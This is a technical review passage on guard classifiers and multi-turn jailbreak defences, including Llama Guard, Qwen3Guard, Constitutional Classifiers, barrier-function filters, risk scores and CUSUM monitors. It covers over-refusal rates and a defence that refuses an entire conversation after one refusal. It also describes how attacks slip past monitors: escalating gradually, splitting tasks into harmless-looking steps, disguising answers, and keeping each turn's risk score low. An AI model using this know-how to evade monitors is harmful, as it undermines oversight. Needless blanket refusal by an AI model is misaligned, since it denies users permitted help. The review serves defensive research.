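To train Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took only the first user message from each conversation in an Anthropic data set. One of Meta's own models wrote new answers, some complying and some refusing, and in-house experts then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers. Llama Guard's input format allows several turns, but these training examples had only one. Some categories were also very small, with just 89 prompts about self-harm.

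An operator can change the list of harms without retraining, because the list is part of the input. To teach Llama Guard to follow whatever list it receives, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from a training example and changed the label to "safe". They tested the model on OpenAI's moderation data set, which uses different categories. Their measure combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags) over all thresholds, and a perfect guard scores 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the input also included a few examples per category. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.856.

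### WildGuard and Qwen3Guard

WildGuard, released in 2024, gives separate verdicts on whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal, according to *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). Testers can use the refusal verdict instead of searching answers for stock refusal phrases.

Qwen3Guard, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), was trained on much more data (1.19 million examples) and supports 119 languages and dialects. It receives the dialogue so far but judges only the user's latest message or the assistant's latest answer. The earlier turns can help it interpret a message such as "Which of those have a garden?" A separate streaming version labels each token as the protected model generates it. The Qwen Team reports that this version is only modestly less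 accurate.

Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for texts that some operators would block and others would allow. To find such texts, the team trained a strict and a permissive classifier on half of the data, had both label the other half, and marked the examples they disagreed on as controversial. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The report is inconsistent about which mix of examples makes a classifier strict. An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

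The choice of mode greatly affects test results. On prompts from one data set with a strict policy, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score (precision and recall combined at a single threshold, out of 100) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive data set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A low score can therefore reflect a difference between the guard's policy and that of the people who labelled the test, rather than a failure to interpret the text.

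This also affects the main comparison. The Qwen Team reports that the largest Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, against 85.8 for WildGuard and 79.4 for Llama Guard 3, but that average uses whichever mode scored better on each set. With a single mode, Qwen3Guard averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. It keeps more of its lead on answers, where it averages 83.6 in strict mode, against 79.9 for WildGuard and 70.7 for Llama Guard 3.

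### When attacks are rare

Test sets contain far more harmful texts than ordinary traffic does. About half of Llama Guard's labelled prompts were unsafe, whereas most users of a chat service never attempt a jailbreak. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is an attack, and that a guard detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages. The share of its alarms that are attacks is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.005} \approx 1.9\%.$$

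Out of a million messages, 100 are attacks and the guard catches 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless messages. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, 99.5% of its alarms would be correct.

If the guard caught every attack, the share of alarms that are real attacks would rise only to about 2%. If it kept its 95% detection rate but flagged a tenth as many harmless messages, that share would rise to 16%. An operator who suspended accounts after a single alarm would mostly punish innocent users.

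False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each harmless message had an independent 0.5% chance of being flagged, 20 of them would carry a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, a chemistry teacher might see many more false alarms than most users.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers designed at Anthropic to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. The researchers were concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a novice would need reliable help with many separate steps.

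The "constitution" is a written list of restricted subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Including permitted subjects trains the classifiers to distinguish them from restricted ones, which reduces over-refusal.

The team used the constitution to produce training data as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions on the restricted and permitted subjects, and then answers them.
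2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or applying known kinds of jailbreak.
4. A language model writes new attacks, some of them with long inputs or several turns.
5. The team adds a large collection of harmless texts from contractors.

When a new threat appears, the team can change the list and generate new data instead of collecting and labelling examples by hand.

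An input classifier reads the whole input before the protected model answers. An output classifier then scores the answer at every token, so the software can stop a harmful answer partway through. For an answer of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

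The sum penalises the classifier whenever its prediction from the first $T'$ tokens is far from the label of the complete answer. The other term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, weighted by $\lambda$, which helps to prevent overfitting.

A single high score is enough to stop the answer. If the threshold is 0.7 and the scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the software stops at the second token. Training therefore gradually replaces each token's score with the highest score so far, which in this example gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. Using the highest score from the start would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect the updates.

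The output classifier receives only the answer, so it could miss a harmful answer that makes sense only alongside the prompt. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts designed to produce answers disguised in this way.

### Red-teaming the prototype

The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimates that 183 actively took part. Participants tried to find a single method that would get answers to ten harmful questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if, by an automated checklist, it had at least half the detail of a typical answer from a model without safety training. The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

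None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to contain many checklist items. One report seemed to succeed completely because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

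Participants could use as many turns as they liked, and some escalated gradually or divided a task into harmless-looking parts. The published success counts combine these attacks with all the others, so they don't show how well the classifiers handled each kind.

The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. This refusal rate may partly explain its success against the red-teamers.

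### The automated test and the practical version

For a more practical version, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers on an expanded list of permitted subjects and adjusted the thresholds. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. The team tested them on 5,681 attempted attacks that used techniques kept out of the training data. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%.

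On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

The practical version therefore has good automated results and few added refusals, but the thousands of hours of human red-teaming were spent on the prototype. Fixed attacks are an easier test than people who can adapt to the defence. The team also ran the improved method, trained on the original weapons list, on a sample of the red-teamers' old prompts. It did better than the prototype and refused 1.74% of traffic, but none of those prompts had been written to attack it.

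### Why the successor reads the prompt and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the earlier design. Some attacks hid a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering it through a longer harmless text. Others hid the answer from the output classifier by disguising it, sometimes so well that it made no sense without the prompt.

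An attacker who uses such a disguise to get past the classifiers may receive worse answers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49% with two attacks of this kind. The gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

The new design uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the conversation. It checks the prompt first, then scores the exchange repeatedly as the answer grows. A disguised answer is easier to recognise when the classifier can also read the instructions for the disguise. The existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so it needed no special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier and now had to read the answers too, so the system cost 50% more to run than the previous one.

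### Sharing the work between cheap and costly checks

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed with a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them, so the small classifier can raise many false alarms without causing refusals.

Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the small one uses a third of a unit. If the small classifier passes 10% of exchanges to the larger one, the average is $0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$ units per exchange. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of this, so the next saving had to come from there.

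The team replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway when it writes its answer. At token $t$, the probe calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. By the team's estimate, such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. With an almost free first stage that passes on 5.5% of traffic, the average cost in the example falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 units.

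A probe that works during generation is difficult to train because each label applies to a complete exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate those sentences as suspicious. The team instead averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and gives each position a weight proportional to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harmful part appears. A high score in a harmless exchange also receives a large weight, so training discourages false alarms.

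The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores, weighted 0.55 and 0.45. In tests on about 7,000 stored exchanges, a similar combination stopped more attacks than either method alone. Operators who rent a model through an API cannot add a probe. The probe may also have the weakness that Bullwinkel and colleagues found in a hidden-state classifier, which rated the same answer less harmful after a longer conversation. Training on whole exchanges, some with several turns, should reduce this problem, but the published figures do not separate long conversations from short ones.

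### Results for the four designs

The next table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Costs are relative to the earlier design.

| Design | Relative cost (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Refusals in real traffic (%) |
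|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

If the earlier design added about 24% to the compute needed to produce answers, as the 2025 version did, the final design would add less than 1%.

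The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the old rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through. Still, no one in the reward programme found a way to get all eight questions answered under the final design, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

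The final design's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic alongside normal operation. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for little of the improvement. The 0.05% includes both attacks and false alarms. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, catching every attack would account for only a fifth of that rate.

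All these results come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also red-teamed versions of the system, but the paper does not give their results separately.

### Comparing guards on security, cost and usefulness

Wang, Ji and colleagues tested openly available guards on the same measures of security, efficiency and usefulness. They measured security by the attack success rate and the share of attacks that pass the guard, efficiency by the added delay and graphics memory, and usefulness by the share of harmless prompts that the guard blocks.

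The table shows their attack success rates for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), averaged here over the seven single-turn attacks. GuardReasoner is a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Guard | Checks the prompt only (%) | Checks the answer with the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023 version) | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| WildGuard | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| GuardReasoner | 2.1 | 3.1 |

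Without a guard, the average was 14.2%, so Llama Guard made little difference. As a prompt filter, it let through 62% of these attacks, but Llama 3 refused most of them itself. The share of attacks that pass a guard can therefore be a misleading measure of the complete system.

Reading the answer reduced false alarms but did not always stop more attacks. WildGuard wrongly flagged over 10% of harmless but risky-sounding prompts when it read only the prompt, and under 5% when it also read the answer. A harmless answer makes it easier to clear a suspicious question. However, guards that read the answer add delay because they have to wait until it is complete, while a prompt filter can sometimes save time by blocking a request before generation starts. GuardReasoner was the slowest guard and used the most memory.

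Wang, Ji and colleagues also combined five equally weighted measures into a single ranking. Prompt Guard, a very small classifier, came first because it was fast and used little memory, even though about 60% of attacks got past it. An operator who cares mainly about security would need different weights.

Guards that are language models can also be attacked. The survey tested them with 203 prompt injections, which are texts meant to replace a model's instructions. None diverted the guards from their task, but the guards flagged only some of them as attacks.

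The survey examines whether three guards that read both the prompt and the answer, which it calls "session-level", stop multi-turn attacks. None did so reliably, and an attack that adapted to the model's replies still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The name is misleading because a guard can read a prompt and its answer without tracking an aim across the conversation, so the result is weak evidence about guards designed to track one.

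### Harmful answers and harmless ones

Over several turns, an output classifier has much the same strength and weakness as an aligner. If a series of ordinary questions ends in dangerous instructions, the classifier can detect them without the earlier messages, provided that the answer is in plain language and its subject is on the list of harms. But when the office worker looking for her surprise party receives only the names of restaurants, the classifier has nothing to flag.

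An exchange classifier given the whole conversation would have all three of her questions, but it would need to be told that the venue is secret. It would also need training on conversations in which individually harmless answers together reveal something they shouldn't.

Adding up risk scores over several turns wouldn't help if every turn scored close to zero. The permitted list in Constitutional Classifiers raises a similar problem because it has to include high-school chemistry for the system to be useful. A classifier that judges each answer separately must therefore allow those explanations, however the user plans to combine them.

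## Defences that read the whole conversation (2025 to 2026)

A defence needs some record of the earlier turns to recognise when individually harmless answers combine into something harmful. An operator can pass the full history to an existing filter after every message, or keep an estimate of risk and update it at each turn.

A filter that receives the full history has all the evidence, but it has to reread the earlier messages after every turn. If each turn adds 300 tokens, it has processed 63,000 tokens by turn 20, compared with 6,000 if it reads each turn once. Storing intermediate results can save some of this work. A long history can also make the relevant part harder to detect. The GPT-3.5 filters that Gibbs and colleagues tested missed more attacks when they read whole conversations. And since the filter makes a new judgement after every message, a long harmless chat can set off a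 false alarm at many points.

A running estimate of risk takes less computation, because the defence reads only the newest turn and a short summary of the earlier ones. But the summary may omit a detail that matters later. Designers must also choose whether old risk fades. If it never does, a long harmless chat about a sensitive subject will eventually cross any threshold, but if it does, an attacker can space out the suspicious messages. Researchers have put much less effort into monitoring many turns or very long texts than into monitoring single answers, according to *Safeguarding agents against decomposition attacks*, a University of Oxford outline for a student project.

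### The Neural Barrier Function

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, took their approach from control theory, which engineers use to keep machines such as robots within safe limits. A safe cruise control does more than avoid collisions. It also avoids any combination of speed and distance from which braking could no longer prevent one. The Neural Barrier Function (NBF) applies the same idea to a conversation:

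1. A small language model converts the user's message at turn $k$ into a list of 768 numbers, $u_k$, that represents its meaning.
2. A safety predictor combines $u_k$ with the current state of the conversation, $x_{k-1}$, and estimates how harmful the protected model's answer would be on a scale from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as a jailbreak.
3. If the predicted risk is too high, the software blocks the message.
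4. Otherwise the protected model answers, and another small network updates the state: $x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k)$. The state starts as a list of zeros.

The predictor's output is the probability of a 5 minus the probability of the likeliest safe score:

$$h(x_{k-1}, u_k) = p(5) - \max_{s \le 4} p(s), \qquad \text{block if } h(x_{k-1}, u_k) + \eta \ge 0.$$

Suppose the predictor gives scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Then $h$ is 0.05 and the software blocks the message, even though the predicted probability of a safe answer is above 50%. The operator can make the filter stricter by raising $\eta$.

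The barrier function is the highest value of $h + \eta$ over all plausible next messages. If it is negative, no such message should be able to cause a jailbreak from the current state. Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if this condition holds at every turn, both for the current state and for the worst state that could follow. However, the proof assumes the predictor's verdicts are correct, so its guarantee applies to the learned model of the conversation, not to the protected model. In use, the software checks only the message the user sent instead of searching for the worst possible one.

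The software updates the state, its summary of the conversation, from the user's messages alone. The protected model's answers helped to train the network, but the filter does not use them when it runs. An operator can therefore put the same filter in front of any model, but the filter cannot detect whether the model refused the last request or answered it in full.

To train the system, Hu and colleagues ran four multi-turn attacks on GPT-3.5, using 1,000 harmful requests from the circuit breakers' training data. GPT-4o scored the answer at every turn. The attacks produced 5,327 conversations, of which 2,254 ended in a jailbreak.

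### What a stricter boundary costs

The next table shows attack success rates (%) on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, without and with the filter. One attack approaches the subject indirectly, one escalates gradually, and one disguises the request as a word game. The last column gives over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model | Indirect approach | Gradual escalation | Word game | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
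| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 3.5 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 72.5 → 32.5 | 0.4 → 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 → 4.0 | 21.5 → 12.0 | 9.5 → 4.5 | 5.2 → 7.4 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 → 4.0 | 35.0 → 15.0 | 32.5 → 10.5 | 5.2 → 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0 → 11.0 | 37.0 → 30.0 | 25.0 → 13.5 | 3.5 → 7.4 |

The filter was trained only on conversations with GPT-3.5, yet it also reduced attacks on models released in 2025. It worked best against the indirect approach. The seven-point drop for gradual escalation on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is small enough to be due to chance.

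The filter is less selective than the over-refusal figures suggest. Hu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.001 for GPT-4o, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 87.0% to 62.7%. They counted every blocked question as wrong, so if the blocked questions were about as hard as the rest, the filter must have blocked about 28% of the exam. The drops for the other four models they tested this way imply nearly the same share. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to general-knowledge questions that were unlike the training data and came without context.

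With $\eta = 0$, GPT-4o kept an MMLU score of 85.1%, but gradual escalation succeeded 48.5% of the time and the word game 64.5%, not far below the rates without a defence. A change of 0.001 in a difference between two probabilities would matter this much only if a large share of ordinary questions lay almost exactly on the boundary. Messages in one of the published conversations were also close to the boundary, with $h$ at −0.0010 for one that the filter allowed and 0.0002 for one that it blocked.

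Hu and colleagues recommend $\eta = 0.0005$ as a compromise. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, settings just below and above this value lowered the MMLU score from 66% to 60% and 56%, and cut the indirect attack's success rate from 42.5% to about 5%. Neither XSTest nor MMLU measures how often the filter would interrupt a long harmless conversation. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, GPT-4o's score fell from 9.35 to 8.77 at the stricter setting.

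Some evidence suggests that the filter also works against attacks it wasn't trained on. A version trained without the indirect attack or the word game still lowered their success rates on Llama 3, from 42.5% to 17.5% for the indirect attack and from 40.5% to 15.0% for the word game.

The adaptive test is less convincing. At each turn, the attacker generated three candidate messages and sent the one with the highest $h$. The success rate against the defended GPT-3.5 rose from 43.0% to 43.5%, a difference of one request out of 200. But the filter is most likely to block the message with the highest $h$. An attacker trying to get past the filter would look for a message with a low $h$ that still advances the attack, and this test did not include such an attacker.

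### Running risk scores

The NBF's state is a list of numbers that an operator cannot interpret. Kulkarni and Namer (2025), in *Temporal Context Awareness*, proposed a supervisor with a score that people can follow. After each exchange, a language model rates the risk of the user's message and the answer together. The software also looks for warning signs, such as a change of subject or language, and updates the score:

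$$R_t = \alpha R_{t-1} + \beta I_t + \gamma P_t.$$

Here $I_t$ is the rating of the newest exchange, $P_t$ is the total weight of the warning signs, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts. In the paper's example, the software warns at a score of 1.65 and blocks the conversation at 2.475.

The example comes from the conversations that Li and colleagues' human red-teamers produced. The first exchange received a rating of 4, with 0.6 for warning signs, and the score was 2.12, so the software issued a warning. The second received a 5, again with 0.6, and the score rose to 3.256, so the software blocked it. If the three weights add up to one, these figures imply $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$:

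$$0.5\cdot 4 + 0.2\cdot 0.6 = 2.12, \qquad 0.3\cdot 2.12 + 0.5\cdot 5 + 0.2\cdot 0.6 = 3.256.$$

With these weights, the second exchange would score 2.62 even with no history, which is enough for a block. So the example does not show that including the first exchange changed the outcome.

The weights also make each exchange's contribution to the score fade quickly, with less than 3% remaining after three more turns. If every exchange has a rating of 2 and no warning signs, the score levels off at about 1.43 and never reaches the warning threshold, however long the conversation lasts. This prevents false alarms from building up in a long harmless chat, but it also lets an attacker continue indefinitely by keeping every exchange at that level.

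Kulkarni and Namer describe their results as consistent across several attack tactics, but they give no attack success rate, detection rate or false-alarm rate. They report that the analysis adds 120 to 150 milliseconds per turn. They also found that errors of only 10% to 15% in the weights or thresholds could cause too many false alarms or dangerous misses, and they expect recalibration for new kinds of conversation to take two to four weeks.

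Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, measured a similar method more thoroughly. Their score for turn $i$ starts from a rating $R_i$ of the user's message, from 1 to 5, and adds a correction for the history:

$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\Omega_{i-1}.$$

The term $\Omega_{i-1}$ is larger if, at the previous turn, the conversation seemed to be heading towards harm or the answer might have helped the user cause it. With $\Omega_{i-1} = 2$, a mildly suspicious message rated 2 scores 3.5. A message rated 5 gets no addition because it is alarming by itself. The software adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns, and a high enough result triggers a refusal.

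Two automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time on undefended Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, both small and from 2024. THRD reduced these rates to between 0.2% and 4.0%, but increased over-refusal on XSTest by 2.8 percentage points on each model. Ma and colleagues compared THRD only with single-turn defences applied at every turn, not with the NBF.

Part of this protection comes from a rule that after one refusal, the software refuses everything else in the conversation. Ma and colleagues justify this for settings where a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, but the longer a harmless conversation runs, the more likely the software is to close it by mistake. If the software wrongly refused 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors were independent, it would permanently close about 22% of harmless conversations within 50 messages. The 2.8-point rise on XSTest does not include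 this effect.

THRD also evaluates each answer only after sending it, and the result affects the next turn, so a harmful answer can reach the user before the score rises. *One Turn Too Late* addresses this by looking for the earliest turn at which sending the draft answer would give the user enough to cause harm. In the office worker's conversation, this would be the third turn, if the defence knew the venue was secret.

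### Sequential monitors and the CUSUM rule

A sequential monitor reassesses the conversation after each message and decides whether it may continue. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* motivates this approach by showing that splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking subtasks reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate from about 50% to 10%.

The later paper *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* tested a small language model as the monitor, carefully prompted to assess all the messages so far. It reports a defence success rate of 93%, better than the guard classifier Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini, with 90% lower cost and 50% less delay. The monitor also remained effective when attackers mixed many unrelated tasks into the conversation.

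Pratap and colleagues later tested a monitor of this type with a statistical stopping rule called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Statisticians originally developed the rule to detect changes in industrial production. Each turn contributes an increment $\ell_i$, and the monitor keeps a running total:

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i), \qquad G_0 = 0.$$

It stops the conversation when $G_i$ reaches a threshold $h$. The increment is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the turn's score is in an attack and in a harmless conversation. An increment of 1.5 means the score is about 4.5 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless conversation. A negative increment means the score is less likely in an attack.

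The table follows two four-turn conversations with a threshold of 3.

| Turn | Increment, conversation A | Total, A | Increment, conversation B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.3 (stop) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The monitor stops conversation A at the second turn but lets all four turns of B through. At this rate, B would take 30 turns to reach the threshold. Because the total cannot fall below zero, an attacker can't use a long harmless introduction to offset later harmful turns. Without that limit, ten turns with an increment of −0.5 would lower the total to −5, and reaching the threshold would then take 8 points of evidence instead of 3.

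Among rules with the same limit on false alarms, CUSUM is proven to have nearly the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change, at least when false alarms are very rare. The proof requires the average increment to be negative in harmless conversations and positive once an attack begins. The standard version also assumes that the increments are independent, but messages in a conversation usually aren't.

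Even when the condition holds, the shortest possible delay may be too long. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average increment, so an attack with very small positive increments can finish before the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. With exact and independent log-likelihood ratios, a threshold of $h$ gives an average time to a false alarm of at least $e^h$ turns, or about 20 turns when $h = 3$. Guaranteeing an average of 1,000 turns requires raising the threshold to about 6.9. If conversation A continued to alternate between 1.5 and 1.8, the monitor would then stop it at turn five, after a four-turn attack had ended.

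### The August 2026 audit of a monitor

Pratap and colleagues ran 1,000 four-turn conversations on each of the six open models from their single-turn tests, splitting harmful aims into messages that looked harmless by themselves. The table shows how many conversations ended in a jailbreak and how many triggered an alarm.

| Model | Jailbroken (%) | Alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.7 | 12.7 |
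| Granite 4.1 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Phi-4 | 56.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 34.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| All 6,000 conversations | 42.10 | 13.82 |

DeepSeek-R1 had refused every undefended single-turn attack, but it was the most vulnerable model here. Only OLMo did well in both tests.

The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 jailbroken conversations, or 12.11%. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474, or 15.1%. Flagging the same number of conversations at random would have caught about 349 jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the condition for CUSUM's guarantee was not met, because the individual messages were too innocuous to produce positive increments on average.

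They call the 3,474 conversations "clean", meaning only that no jailbreak occurred. The audit describes the whole set as attacks and mentions no separate group of harmless conversations, so the 15.1% is not an ordinary false-alarm rate. If an alarm stopped an attack in time, that conversation would also count as clean, which could help explain why Gemma had many alarms and few jailbreaks. But even if all 523 flagged conversations would otherwise have ended in a jailbreak, the monitor would have flagged only 27% of the successful or stopped attacks.

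The gap between 12.11% and the original monitor's 93% is harder to interpret because both the monitors and the attacks differed. The auditors chose CUSUM, which the original framework does not specify. CUSUM only sums scores for individual turns, whereas a language model that reads several messages together can detect their combined purpose. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the subtasks in the original benchmark looked more suspicious individually than theirs did.

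A keyword scorer, which cannot detect a harmful aim expressed in ordinary words, assessed half of the 6,000 records, and a language model assessed the other half. The audit does not report the two halves separately. If each half had the same number of jailbreaks and the keyword scorer caught none, the language model would have caught about 24% of those in its half, which is twice the published figure but still far below 93%.

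The audit also has no multi-turn test without the monitor. It compares the 42.10% with the 13.33% average for single-turn attacks without a defence, so the two figures differ in both the kind of attack and the use of a monitor. The monitor itself could have greatly reduced the rate, left it unchanged or increased it.

Choosing a different stopping rule may not help much. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a simple threshold, calibrated to limit the risk of errors, performed about as well as more complex sequential tests on mathematical reasoning and red-teaming data. A monitor that gets no useful signal from individual turns will probably fail with either rule.

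### Training on multi-turn attacks

A developer can retrain the protected model on multi-turn attacks instead of adding a monitor. The model already processes the whole history, so it only has to learn when to refuse. *TRACE* (2026) compares the training data of several defences and notes that STAIR, which trains models to reason about safety, used 50,000 examples but no multi-turn jailbreaks, whereas Red-Queen-Guard used 11,200 multi-turn conversations.

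Hu and colleagues tested such training as an alternative to the NBF. They took the attack conversations from their training data, replaced the harmful answers with refusals and fine-tuned Llama 3 on the result. The success rate fell from 42.5% to 7.0% for the indirect attack and from 45.0% to 26.5% for gradual escalation, but rose from 40.5% to 44.0% for the word game. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 7.8% to more than 21%.

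They attribute the word game's higher success rate to harmless examples in the fine-tuning data, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Their results also suggest that the choice of attacks to train on matters. When they left the indirect attack and the word game out of the training data, the word game succeeded only 21.0% of the time. Phi-4 showed the same pattern: the word game succeeded 46.5% of the time when the training data included both attacks and 21.0% when it left them out. Adding examples of an attack therefore does not always make a model more resistant to it, so a developer would have to test each new training mix against every kind of attack.

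## Single-turn defences measured on multi-turn attacks (2025 to 2026)

Researchers usually test their own defence on attacks and models they choose themselves, so it is hard to tell whether, for example, a paraphraser protects better than an aligner model. Gong and colleagues made this comparison easier in their 2026 paper on their own defence, D-Judge, by running ten existing defences against the same five multi-turn attacks.

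### Ten defences against the same attacks

The protected model was OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), and the goals were 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Language models carried out all five attacks. One escalates gradually, one asks a series of questions that move closer to the goal, one approaches the subject indirectly, one begins with small requests, and one uses a team of cooperating models. ASR here is the share of goals that an attack achieved.

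The table gives the average over the five attacks, the relative reduction in that average, and the smallest and largest fall for any single attack. When ProAct detects a refusal, it changes how the answer looks so that the attacker's software stops early.

| Defence | Kind | Mean ASR (%) | Relative reduction (%) | Fall by attack (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.3 | – | – |
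| SmoothLLM | Altered copies of the prompt | 55.2 | 5 | 0.8 to 8.2 |
| Paraphrase | Rewritten prompt | 54.6 | 6 | 1.9 to 6.3 |
| Temporal Context Awareness | Conversation-level | 54.2 | 7 | 1.9 to 5.7 |
| Neural Barrier Function | Conversation-level | 50.2 | 14 | 6.3 to 11.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard classifier | 48.1 | 17 | 7.1 to 11.3 |
| Aligner | Aligner model | 47.3 | 19 | 9.5 to 13.2 |
| WildGuard | Guard classifier | 46.1 | 21 | 3.1 to 18.3 |
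| Backtranslation | Prompt guessed from the answer | 44.6 | 24 | 6.4 to 20.6 |
| ProAct | Altered answer | 42.4 | 27 | 2.9 to 32.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard classifier | 40.4 | 31 | 9.0 to 27.1 |
| D-Judge | Altered answer | 8.6 | 85 | 19.1 to 69.8 |

SmoothLLM, which had stopped nearly all GCG attacks in its original tests, made almost no difference here. SmoothLLM, paraphrasing and Temporal Context Awareness each lowered the average attack success rate by no more than about four percentage points, a gap that chance alone could produce if the test runs were independent. But all three lowered the rate on all five attacks, so they may have a small real effect.

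The five best existing defences can all use the protected model's answer as well as the prompt. This suits these attacks, which aim for a final answer that is harmful even without the earlier messages. But even Qwen3Guard let through more than two thirds of the otherwise successful attacks, and Aligner let through about four fifths. A lack of conversation history can't fully explain those failures.

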